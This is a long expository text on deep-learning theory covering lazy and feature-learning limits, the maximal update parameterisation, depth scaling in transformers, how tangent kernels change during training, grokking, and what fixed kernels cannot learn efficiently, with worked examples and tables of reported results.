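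Even this transfer requires keeping the old output layer. Yang and Hu proved that if we replace it with a new random head, pretraining in the NTK limit is no better than starting from random weights, even if we then train the whole network. A study by Maddox and colleagues seemed to show transfer with tangent kernels, but they computed the kernel after ordinary training, when the network had already learned its features.

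A commenter asked whether ordinary networks should therefore learn features less as they grow. The author answered that people usually increase the depth along with the width, so the limit does not apply. But even when only the width grows, feature learning need not stop, because the factor 1/√N in the formula is a choice.

### A scaling that lets the units move

Replace 1/√N with N^(−s), and multiply the learning rate by N^q. The calculation above then gives a change of order N^(q−s) in each unit and N^(q−2s+1) in the output. Halverson lists three requirements for a useful limit: the features start at a finite size, the predictions change in finite time, and so do the features. The first holds here for any s. The other two require both exponents to be zero, so s and q must both equal 1:

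f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x), with the learning rate multiplied by N

This is the mean-field parameterisation. It corresponds to the critical multiplier 1/m that separates lazy from active training in the analysis by Chizat and colleagues. The table gives typical sizes for N = 10,000.

| | Sum divided by √N | Sum divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| Initial output | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |
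| Change in each unit | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change along the output weights | 1 | 100 |
| Change along an unrelated readout | 0.01 | 1 |

In the linear example, training both layers now changes wⱼ to about 1.10wⱼ + 0.46aⱼ, however wide the network is. Each unit contributes less to the output, so it has to move further to correct the same error.

### Kernel limits and feature-learning limits

Yang and Hu extended this analysis to deep networks. They considered a family of parameterisations in which a fixed multiplier on each layer's weights, the initial size of those weights, and the learning rate can each scale as a power of the width. They excluded unstable choices, for which activations or outputs grow without limit as the width increases, and trivial ones, for which the output never changes.

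For the remaining choices, the last hidden layer's activations change by order N^(−r), where r is determined by the scaling exponents. Every such choice falls into one of two exclusive cases in the infinite-width limit. If r is zero, the network learns features, and if r is positive, it follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

| Parameterisation | Multipliers (first, middle, last layer) | Initial size of weights (first, middle, last layer) | Learning rate | Change in last hidden layer |
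|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/√N, 1/√N | 1/N | 1/√N |
| NTK | 1, 1/√N, 1/√N | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/√N |
| Maximal update | √N, 1, 1/√N | 1/√N, 1/√N, 1/√N | 1 | 1 |

At initialisation, the first two rows give exactly the same random networks, because the product of each multiplier and the corresponding initial size is the same in both. The third differs only in its output layer, which is smaller by a factor of √N.

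The standard parameterisation, which most software uses by default, becomes a kernel method because its learning rate must shrink as the network widens. In a network with two hidden layers of width N, one step of training the middle layer changes the output by about N times the learning rate. The learning rate must therefore shrink as 1/N to keep the output finite, and each hidden unit moves by only 1/√N. Yang and Hu confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the largest usable learning rate falls in this way as a standard ReLU network widens.

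Dividing the output by √N makes it less sensitive to the hidden units, so the learning rate can stay constant as N grows and units in the middle layers can move by order 1. The first layer would still move by only order 1/N, because it has a fixed number of inputs instead of N. Multiplying the first layer by √N and dividing its initial weights by √N increases its movement by a factor of N without changing the initial network.

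The result is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. It is the only stable choice in the family in which every layer's update has an effect of order 1 and the initial output weights pass on the changes in the hidden layer. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that μP is "maximal" because making any of the multipliers grow faster with width would cause the activations or their changes to grow without bound. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field formula above.

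Yang and Hu proved the division into two kinds of limit only for fully connected networks with tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. Outside these conditions, a fixed tangent kernel does not always mean fixed representations. For example, if a linear network with one hidden layer uses the mean-field scaling and only its incoming weights are trained, its hidden units move by order 1, but the tangent kernel stays fixed because the output is linear in the trained weights. The result also doesn't imply that standard networks of ordinary width fail to learn features, since it concerns only the infinite-width limit.

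### Experiments at infinite width

Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit exactly for two tasks. One was Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. They trained the vectors on two collections of Wikipedia text and tested them on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Training text | μP, width 256 | μP, width 1,024 | μP, infinite width | NTK, infinite width |
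|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0% |
| fil9 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the theory, because the test uses the hidden layer directly and the word vectors stay random in the NTK limit. The model in effect picks one of the about 71,000 words in text8 at random. The steady improvement with width is more informative, because it suggests that finite μP networks are approaching their own limit instead of losing their features.

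The other task suited the fixed kernel better. A model was given one example of each of five handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset and had to classify new examples. Yang and Hu first trained its initial weights on many such tasks so that it could adapt to a new one in a few gradient steps, and they kept the output layer throughout. The NTK limit of a linear network with one hidden layer reached 41.68 per cent accuracy, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. A linear μP network with only eight hidden units reached 64.54 per cent, and wider ones did better. The infinite-width μP network, although linear, also beat the fixed kernels of ReLU networks, so learning features mattered more than nonlinearity on this task.

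Both tasks used networks that were linear in their inputs. For nonlinear networks, the time needed to compute the feature-learning limit can grow exponentially with the number of training steps, so Yang and Hu checked them only for a few steps on random data.

### A theory in which the kernels evolve

Bordelon and Pehlevan found a way to calculate this limit that takes less computation. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, solves the equations from the previous section, which still describe training through kernels, but with kernels that can change.

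In a very wide layer, the units behave like independent draws from a single distribution of training histories. The kernels determine this distribution and are themselves computed from averages over it. To solve for both, one guesses the kernels, samples the histories of many units, recomputes the kernels from the samples, and repeats until the kernels stop changing. The resulting kernels do not depend on the random draw of initial weights, as in the NTK limit, but they do depend on the training data.

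A number γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. For one hidden layer, the network is

f(x) = (1/(γ₀N)) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x), with the learning rate multiplied by γ₀²N

Setting γ₀ = 1 gives the mean-field formula, and γ₀ = 1/√N gives back the original one. For a linear network and a single input of length 1, Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations reduce to one line. If the output starts at zero and the target is y, then

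df/dt = 2√(1 + γ₀²f²) · (y − f)

The square root is the mean squared activation of the hidden units, which starts at 1, and twice the square root is the tangent kernel. The kernel therefore grows as the output moves towards its target, and this growth speeds up training. With a target of 1:

| γ₀ | Mean squared activation at the end | Time to remove 99% of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00005 | 2.30 |
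| 1 | 1.41 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.37 |

The first row corresponds to the original formula with 10,000 units.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the full theory on tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. It predicted the distribution of preactivations before and after training, and its kernels matched those of real networks almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above. They then compared it with simpler approximations on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units and γ₀ = 1. A fixed kernel gave the wrong loss curve, even with its first correction in powers of γ₀. Treating the forward and backward weights as independent also failed, because the same matrix carries activations forward and errors back, and training correlates the two signals.

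The theory also predicts that changing the width while keeping γ₀ fixed will leave training almost unchanged. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels, trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, did behave very similarly.

Kernel regression also survives in a modified form. If we add weight decay of strength λ to a homogeneous network of degree q and training settles down, Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the final output is

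f(x) = k(x)(K + λqI)⁻¹y

where k and K come from the tangent kernel at the end of training. The formula describes the trained network correctly, but one cannot use it in advance without predicting how the kernel will change.

Computing that prediction for P examples and T steps takes time proportional to P³T³, which is less work than training a real network only if the width is much greater than PT. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, the width would have to be well over a million units. The derivation also relies on methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, and it assumes that P and T stay fixed as the width grows.

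### Laziness in deep transformers

μP keeps features moving as width increases, but it doesn't say how to scale depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied this problem in transformers, where each block adds its result to a running hidden representation:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−p) Fₗ(hₗ)

L is the number of layers, and p, written α in the paper, lies between 1/2 and 1. If p were below 1/2, the initial representation would grow without bound as depth increased.

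They illustrate the effect of p with a block that multiplies h by two single-number weights, so F(h) = W₂W₁h. Changing both weights changes the block's output by

L^(−p)h(W₂ΔW₁ + W₁ΔW₂) + L^(−p)h ΔW₁ΔW₂

The first term, the linearised change, should be of order 1/L so that the changes from all the layers add up to a finite amount. This requires weight changes of order L^(p−1), which make the second term L^(p−1) times the size of the first. At p = 1/2 this ratio is 10 per cent for 100 layers and keeps shrinking with depth, but at p = 1 it does not shrink.

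Dey and colleagues call a layer lazy with respect to some of the weights below it if the layer's change after an update to those weights approaches the linearised change as the network grows. A network with p = 1/2 is lazy in this sense even though its hidden representations move by a finite amount. Each block gets closer to being linear in its own weights, so the network loses the joint effects of changing several weight matrices within a block.

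They named the choice p = 1 CompleteP, combined it with μP for width, and adjusted the optimiser's other settings to match. They then trained models with about 1.5 billion non-embedding weights on 20 tokens per weight. The table gives the validation loss, and μP there has no correction for depth.

| Model | μP | p = 1/2 | p = 1 (CompleteP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
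| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

CompleteP used 11.8 per cent less computation than μP at 32 layers and 34.4 per cent less at 179 layers. According to Dey and colleagues, this is because settings tuned on a shallow μP model become unsuitable as depth increases. The comparison between p = 1/2 and p = 1, where the loss fell by 0.040 and 0.087, is more relevant to laziness.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of laziness, since the p = 1/2 models may have done worse partly because their settings were wrong. Dey and colleagues tuned the models at a depth of two layers, and in shorter tests with up to 128 layers, the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only for p = 1. They argue that laziness causes this problem too, because the best settings for a shallow model depend on nonlinear effects that disappear in a deep one. That is plausible, but they measured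 the gap between the true and linearised changes only in the two-weight toy model, not in the transformers.

Representations can also change without maximal updates. Li's *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit* analyses one training step when depth and width grow in proportion, the case in which Hanin and Nica found that the kernel can move. To keep the network stable, Li uses activation functions that become closer to linear as the network grows. With depth d, each layer's own weight update changes that layer's output by order 1/(d√N), well below the 1/d that the depth version of μP requires. The forward kernels still change by a finite amount because these changes accumulate across layers. Li therefore suggests judging feature learning by the change in the kernels rather than by the size of each layer's own update.

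## How does the kernel change while a network learns?

The output equation stays exact when the kernel changes, but using it then requires a second equation for the kernel itself. Write eᵢ for the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ under the squared loss, and H(x) for the matrix of second derivatives of f(x) with respect to the weights. As the weights move, the Jacobian at x changes at the rate H(x)·dw/dt, and dw/dt is −Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀeᵢ. Applying the product rule to Θₜ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ gives

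dΘₜ(x, x′)/dt = −Σᵢ Θₜ⁽³⁾(x, x′, xᵢ) eᵢ

Θₜ⁽³⁾(x, x′, z) = J(x)H(x′)J(z)ᵀ + J(x′)H(x)J(z)ᵀ

The new kernel Θ⁽³⁾ takes three inputs, x, x′ and z, and measures how strongly an error at z changes the similarity between x and x′. The tangent kernel therefore changes fastest when the errors are large and the output curves strongly as the weights move, and it stops changing once every error is zero.

### An endless chain of equations

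This equation isn't closed either, because Θ⁽³⁾ also depends on the moving weights. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived the infinite sequence of equations for fully connected networks. Each kernel Θ⁽ʳ⁾ takes r inputs and changes at a rate set by the errors and the next kernel, Θ⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾. To get a usable system, one has to end the sequence by freezing one of the kernels at its initial value. Freezing the tangent kernel gives lazy training.

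In the two-weight network with output ab, the tangent kernel is a² + b², Θ⁽³⁾ is 4ab, and Θ⁽⁴⁾ is four times the tangent kernel. Suppose both weights start at 1 and training raises the output from 1 to 2.

| Frozen kernel | Tangent kernel at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | 2.00 |
| Θ⁽³⁾ | 3.46 |
| Θ⁽⁴⁾ | 3.89 |
| None | 4.00 |

Each further equation makes the approximation more accurate. If both weights start at 10 and the output again has to rise by 1, freezing Θ⁽³⁾ gives a final kernel of 201.99, compared with the true value of 202.

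Huang and Yau proved that truncating the chain of kernels in a similar way works for wide networks because the higher kernels are small. With the 1/√m scaling of the infinite-width theorem, each kernel is about √m times smaller than the one before. Flipping the sign of every output weight also flips the sign of Θ⁽³⁾, so Θ⁽³⁾ averages to zero over the random initial weights and starts even smaller, at about 1/m. The tangent kernel therefore drifts at a rate of order 1/m, which confirms Lee and colleagues' measurements.

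This truncation is accurate only for a limited training time. If we freeze the kernel with p inputs, the error in the outputs grows roughly as (t/√m)ᵖ, times a factor that depends on the data, where t is the training time and m is the width. Freezing Θ⁽³⁾ describes training all the way to convergence only if the width is much larger than n³, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, n³ is a billion units. The proof also assumes gradient flow and a smooth activation function.

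A short chain describes small departures from lazy training. That justification does not hold in the limits where kernels evolve even at infinite width, or in many trained classifiers. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point to neural collapse, in which the forward kernel of the last hidden layer becomes the outer product of the network's outputs. This replaces the initial kernel completely, which is too large a change to treat as a small correction.

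### Fast change, then slow change

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how the kernel of an ordinary image classifier changes during training. They trained ResNet20, a small residual network, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They compared kernel matrices from different times by cosine similarity, which ignores changes in overall size. The kernel changed quickly for the first few epochs and then at a slower, nearly constant rate. A run with a constant learning rate showed the same pattern, so it was not just a result of lowering the learning rate late in training.

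The early period also determined which region of low loss the network ended up in. Fort and colleagues copied the network partway through training and trained the copies on different random batches. If they made the copies after two or three epochs, the error stayed low all along the straight line between the copies' final weights. Copies made earlier ended up in separate regions of low loss.

To find out when the kernel became useful, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there, and trained only the linearised model from then on. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched 200 epochs of ordinary training. They stopped the linearised training when its test error was lowest, so these are best-case results.

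Another version of the experiment kept the real network but switched to a very small learning rate. During the first few epochs, this network did better than the linearised model, so the linear approximation was poor even with small steps. Later the two performed about equally, so most of the remaining gap to ordinary training must come from its larger steps.

### How the kernel turns towards the target

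The usual measure of whether a change in the kernel helps is kernel alignment. For a kernel matrix K and targets y, it is

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖·‖y‖²)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. A is 1 if K is proportional to yyᵀ, so that its only nonzero eigenvalue belongs to the target. For the wide ReLU network with kernel values of 1 and 0.55, A is 0.96 if the two targets are 1 and 1, but only 0.28 if they are 1 and −1.

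Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units to tell odd digits from even ones. Its loss fell much faster than it would have with a frozen kernel. The kernel had grown, which speeds up training by itself, so they also calculated the loss for the initial kernel scaled up to the final kernel's size. The real network still learned faster, so the change in the kernel's direction must account for part of the speed. The alignment also rose substantially before levelling off.

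They then asked what kernel change would be ideal for fast training. In their toy model, the features themselves follow the gradient that most reduces the next step's loss, at a rate γ. If the outputs start at zero, the kernel ends at

K∞ = K₀ + γyyᵀ

With γ = 1 and targets of 1 and −1, this raises the alignment in the two-input example from 0.28 to 0.85. Real networks train weights instead of features, but deep linear networks with small initial weights end with a kernel of the same form, with the number of hidden layers replacing γ. Deeper networks should therefore align more strongly, which Shan and Bordelon confirmed in ReLU networks trained on digits.

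Networks with several outputs also develop a different kernel for each output. At infinite width, all outputs share one fixed kernel. In a trained ReLU network, however, the kernel for the digit 3, for example, aligned most with the targets for that digit. Shan and Bordelon traced this to the incoming weights of the hidden units. In a simplified classification problem, the part of each output's kernel that comes from these weights grew about twice as fast towards its own target as towards the others. The kernels of linear networks did not specialise in this way.

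A changing kernel affects both the order in which a network learns examples and the speed. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained two copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after giving 15 per cent of the training images random labels. They trained one copy normally. In the other, they multiplied the change in the output by 100, which kept its kernel almost fixed. They compared the copies at equal loss on the correctly labelled images, so the difference in speed did not affect the comparison. The normal copy learned mostly the correct labels for much longer before memorising the wrong ones, and it reached a lower test loss. The lazy copy soon began learning the correct and wrong labels together.

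However, high alignment does not guarantee good predictions. Canatar and Pehlevan trained 36 image classifiers with different optimisers, batch sizes and data augmentation, all to at least 95 per cent training accuracy, and measured the alignment of each layer's forward kernel. Alignment rose from the first layers to the last. In one network, the last two layers had an alignment of almost 1 on the training images, but test accuracy was only 75.2 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for the best network. Across the networks, momentum correlated strongly with alignment on the training set (0.94) but only moderately with test accuracy (0.45).

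### Alignment before the loss falls

A trained network can equal kernel regression even if its kernel changed a great deal during training. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) showed that this happens if the kernel changes direction only while it is still very small, which they call silent alignment.

The one-unit network f(x) = a(b·x) is enough to show how the kernel changes. The two input coordinates are independent, with equal variance, and the target is the first coordinate. Training starts at a = 0.01 and b = (0, 0.01), so the hidden unit at first responds only to the second coordinate, which is irrelevant to the target.

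| Time | Output at (1, 0), target 1 | Kernel at (1, 0) | Kernel at (0, 1) | Ratio of the kernel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 5.3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| End | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

By time 3, the ratio has almost reached its final value, although the network has produced only 1 per cent of the target output. At first, a and the relevant component of b make each other grow exponentially, and they soon outweigh the irrelevant component. The output is the product of a and the relevant component, so it stays tiny until both are fairly large. If both layers start ten times smaller, the kernel changes direction just as quickly, but the output takes until time 7.6 to reach half its target.

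After time 3, the kernel changes only in size. Multiplying a kernel by a growing number speeds up training without changing the path the outputs follow, so the result is the same as training with the final kernel throughout. The earlier kernel was not proportional to the final one, but it was too small to move the outputs much. The final function is therefore kernel regression with the final kernel, up to an error that vanishes as the initial weights approach zero.

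Atanasov and colleagues found the same sequence in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 images of zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment settled at about time 50, while the loss and the kernel's size only began to change at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel predicted the network's outputs on new images well, and regression with the initial kernel predicted them poorly. A larger residual network trained on 100 images gave a similar, less exact result. In linear networks with more layers, shrinking the initial weights slows both the alignment and the fall in loss, so it no longer separates them as cleanly, though alignment still came earlier in the experiments.

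These experiments used whitened images, which Atanasov and colleagues had transformed so that they varied equally in every direction. Ordinary images are anisotropic: they vary far more in some directions than in others. Early in training, the weights grow along the correlation between inputs and targets, Σβ, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and β is the direction that determines the target. If the inputs have variances of 4 and 1 and the target depends equally on both coordinates, Σβ points along (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away from β. The weights first turn towards Σβ and have to turn again, towards β, as the errors shrink. By then the kernel is large, so the outputs accumulate movements made under kernels with different directions, and in general no single kernel regression reproduces the result. (In linear networks, the final kernel still gives the right function, for a separate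 reason.)

When Atanasov and colleagues only partly whitened CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel predicted a ReLU network less accurately as the images became more anisotropic. Even without whitening, the final kernel predicted the network much better than the initial kernel did.

### Large steps

A large learning rate can also change the kernel, an effect that gradient flow leaves out. With a learning rate of η and a fixed kernel, training diverges if any of the kernel's eigenvalues exceeds 2/η. In a real network, the growing errors can change the kernel until training becomes stable again. Lewkowycz and colleagues described this in wide networks in 2020 and named it the catapult mechanism.

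The two-weight network with target 0 has exact equations for one step:

f → f(1 − ηΘ + η²f²)

Θ → Θ + ηf²(ηΘ − 4)

If ηΘ lies between 2 and 4, a small output grows in size at each step, but the kernel Θ shrinks, and it shrinks faster as the output grows. With η = 1, the stability limit is Θ = 2, and training from f = 0.1 and Θ = 3 goes as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
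| Output | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.70 | 0.91 | −0.34 | −0.14 |
| Kernel | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.95 | 2.79 | 2.20 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix. With the squared loss, it is nearly proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue. In many standard networks, the sharpness starts below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that during full-batch gradient descent it then rises to about 2/η and fluctuates around that value, a state they called the edge of stability.

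Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied how the kernel's direction changes in this state. They trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Each network started from the same weights at every learning rate and trained to about the same loss. Larger learning rates gave the kernel higher final alignment with the target, because more of the target lay along the leading eigenvectors. The alignment rose mainly in the short periods when the sharpness was falling.

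| Network | Steps with falling sharpness | Change in alignment | Steps with rising sharpness | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 12 | +0.057 | 36 | −0.015 |
| Vision transformer | 55 | +0.021 | 240 | −0.010 |

Jiang and colleagues also found that adding a sharpness penalty to gradient flow raises the alignment, which suggests that falling sharpness is a cause of the alignment. The kernel of their two-layer linear network shows how this could work. After early training, the outputs are cv and the kernel is c²XᵀX + vvᵀ, where c is the norm of the output weights, v holds the hidden values and X holds the inputs. If the first term dominates the sharpness, lowering the sharpness means lowering c. To keep the outputs at the target y, v must then grow to y/c, so vvᵀ, the part of the kernel that points along the target, grows as c²XᵀX shrinks.

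An earlier experiment linked a large learning rate to lower test error. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 examples labelled by a simple teacher function. With a learning rate of 0.1, stochastic gradient descent left the overall distribution of the kernel's eigenvalues unchanged, and the test error was 0.369, worse than the 0.319 from regression with the initial kernel. With a learning rate of 22, one eigenvalue separated from the rest, its eigenvector aligned with the teacher, and the test error fell to 0.238.

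### Grokking

In silent alignment, the kernel aligns with the task before the training loss falls. If it aligns long afterwards, the network can fit its training data early but predict new data well only much later. Power and colleagues discovered this delay in 2022 and called it grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that such a network first uses its initial kernel to reach a solution that predicts new data poorly, then leaves lazy training and learns features.

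They tested this on a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights:

f(x) = (α/N) Σⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The target is ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β in the D-dimensional input space. The initial kernel has eigenvalues of 1/D for linear functions and of order 1/D² for quadratic ones, so it strongly favours linear functions, but the target has no linear part. Learning the target with this kernel takes about D² examples, whereas a network that can turn its weights towards β needs only about D. With 100 input dimensions and 1,000 examples, a network should therefore predict well only if it learns features.

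The test loss matched this account. It rose at first because the network was fitting the training data partly with linear functions. After one to two thousand epochs, the linear part shrank, the weights aligned with β, and the test loss fell. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

Three variables control the delay:

- The multiplier α sets how lazy training is. Raising it lengthened the delay, and a very large α gave a poor final result because the network never left its initial kernel. A small enough α removed the delay.
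- Lowering ε makes the initial kernel fit the target worse. This also lengthened the delay, but the final test loss was lower, since the network had to learn better features to fit the data at all.
- With too few examples the network never generalised, and with enough of them the training and test losses fell together.

They also varied the fit between kernel and target by using eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix as labels. The network generalised at once with the first eigenvector, grokked with the seventieth, and never generalised with the hundredth.

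Other researchers have attributed grokking mainly to the size of the weights or to the optimiser. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits by starting with large weights. Varma and colleagues argued that weight decay gradually favours a generalising circuit over a memorising one because the generalising circuit is more efficient. Thilak and colleagues blamed instabilities in adaptive optimisers. In response, Kumar and colleagues trained a network on modular arithmetic, the classic grokking task, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. It grokked while the norm of its weights increased. They also removed the delay on Liu and colleagues' digits by lowering α without changing the initial weights, and nearly removed it in a one-layer transformer trained with an adaptive optimiser.

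These counterexamples show that neither weight decay nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary for grokking. They don't show how much each contributes when it is present, and Kumar and colleagues accept that both may amplify the effect. Their evidence is weaker for the transformer than for the polynomial task. Changing α changed the delay as they predicted, but this is only indirect evidence that the transformer's memorising phase is kernel regression.

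Work from 2025 partly reconciles the accounts. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift to the feature-learning one. On this view, weight decay triggers or speeds up the departure from lazy training, which fits earlier findings that the transition comes later and less sharply without weight decay. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to a badly chosen starting point, which one can correct by scaling up the targets or scaling down the inputs, initial weights or outputs. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear.

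### What a kernel computed after training explains

After training, one can compute the network's final kernel and use it for regression. If the resulting predictor reproduces the network's outputs on new inputs, as it did in the silent-alignment experiments, it compactly describes the learned function.

In 2020 Pedro Domingos showed that any model trained by gradient descent can be written as a sum over its training examples, using a kernel averaged along the path of training. Atanasov and colleagues point out that this sum differs from kernel regression because its weights depend on the input being predicted, whereas kernel regression uses the same weights for every input.

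Even a good match does not explain why the network learned one set of features instead of another. Training builds the targets into the final kernel, as the term γyyᵀ shows, so high alignment on the training set is partly guaranteed. In one of Shan and Bordelon's experiments, the kernel aligned even with random labels, where there was nothing to generalise. Predicting the final kernel before training requires solving the equations for its change, including all the higher kernels they involve. Deep linear networks with small initial weights are an exception because a formula gives their final kernel in advance, but the only feature in that formula is β, the direction that defines the target.

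## What can a fixed kernel learn, and what does it miss?

Given enough data, regression with a kernel from a wide nonlinear network can approximate practically any continuous function. But for some simple targets, a fixed kernel needs vastly more examples than a network that adapts its features. The clearest case is a target that depends on a single hidden direction.

### One direction among many

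Draw inputs x uniformly from a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and label them with

f*(x) = g(β·x)

where β is an unknown direction of length 1 and g is a function of one number. Everything in the input that is perpendicular to β is irrelevant.

If the initial weights are independent normal draws, the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. On the sphere, the kernel therefore depends only on x·x′. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues worked out what such kernels can learn in their 2019 paper, *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*.

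Any function on the sphere splits into polynomial parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Rotating both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so it treats β like any other direction, and all the polynomials of degree k share one eigenvalue, of order 1/dᵏ. There are about dᵏ/k! independent polynomials of degree k. The target contains only one of them for each degree, but kernel regression has to estimate the coefficients of all of them, which takes about as many examples as there are coefficients.

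The theorem applies when d is large. If the number of examples is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), any method based on a rotation-invariant kernel has squared test error at least equal to the size of the part of f* with degree above ℓ. Kernel ridge regression (kernel regression with a penalty on large coefficients) reaches this bound.

Suppose g is a ReLU and d is 100. The last column below gives the share of the target's variance left after the kernel has learned every part up to the degree in that row.

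| Degree | Independent polynomials of that degree | Variance still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 27% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 1.4% |

A ReLU is a fairly easy target because most of it is linear or quadratic. It has no cubic part, so the third row shows no improvement. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ is much harder because it has no part of degree below three. A kernel therefore does no better than always predicting zero until the number of examples approaches the order of d³.

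Training a network with one hidden unit, g(w·x), only requires estimating the d components of w. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for suitable g, gradient descent can do this with a constant multiple of d log d examples. For d = 100, d log d is about 460. Beyond that, the test error falls in proportion to (d log d)/n, where n is the number of examples. The network needs fewer examples than a fixed kernel because gradient descent first estimates the direction of w, and then only the values of g along that direction matter.

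The comparison favours the network in one respect, because its single unit already has the right g. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general proof that gradient descent could learn targets with several hidden directions. By contrast, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, extended the result that kernels are biased towards low-degree polynomials to a wide range of input distributions.

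Finite width imposes a similar limit even with unlimited data. For inputs of dimension d, a one-hidden-layer network linearised in its first-layer weights can fit polynomials only up to degree ℓ + 1 if its width lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). In simulations with 30 and 50 dimensions, such models predicted a sum of cubic terms no better than a constant guess did.

### What one large gradient step adds

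A network can find the direction with very little training. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied a network after one gradient step on the weights into its hidden units. They then fitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data. In their setting, the number of examples, the input dimension and the width grow in proportion, so a fixed rotation-invariant kernel can learn only the linear part of the target.

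The output starts close to zero, so the error at each example is roughly minus its label. The step therefore moves unit i's incoming weights by approximately

(constant) × aᵢ × (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ

where aᵢ is the unit's output weight. All the units move along the same line, the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. If g has a linear part, that average points roughly along β. For a ReLU target with its mean subtracted, 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions give a direction about 20 degrees from β, whereas a randomly chosen direction would be nearly perpendicular to it.

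Whether this helps with the nonlinear part depends on the step size. If the learning rate stays constant as the network widens, each unit's preactivation moves by only about 1/√N. Ba and colleagues proved that the new features are then better than the random ones but still can't outperform the best linear model. Multiplying the learning rate by √N makes each preactivation move by order 1, as in the maximal update parameterisation. When g and the activation function are both the error function (erf), the test error then falls as d/n, well below the limit for fixed kernels. When both are tanh, the test error also falls below that limit once there are enough examples per dimension.

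Ba and colleagues stress that the advantage holds only for some combinations of target and activation function. The first step also relies on the target's linear part, so the result does not cover x₁³ − 3x₁. In general, learning a good representation probably takes more than one step.

### When the data point to the answer

The sphere is the worst case for a kernel in one important way, because its inputs vary equally in every direction and so don't indicate which direction matters. In photographs, by contrast, most of the variation lies in coarse patterns of light and dark, and these patterns also contain most of the information about what the photographs show.

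Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, put this into a model. The target depends on d₀ of the d dimensions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance in those dimensions as in the others. The kernel then behaves as if the dimension were

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

and learning the parts of degree ℓ takes about d_eff^ℓ examples. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16:

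| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for the quadratic part, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 |
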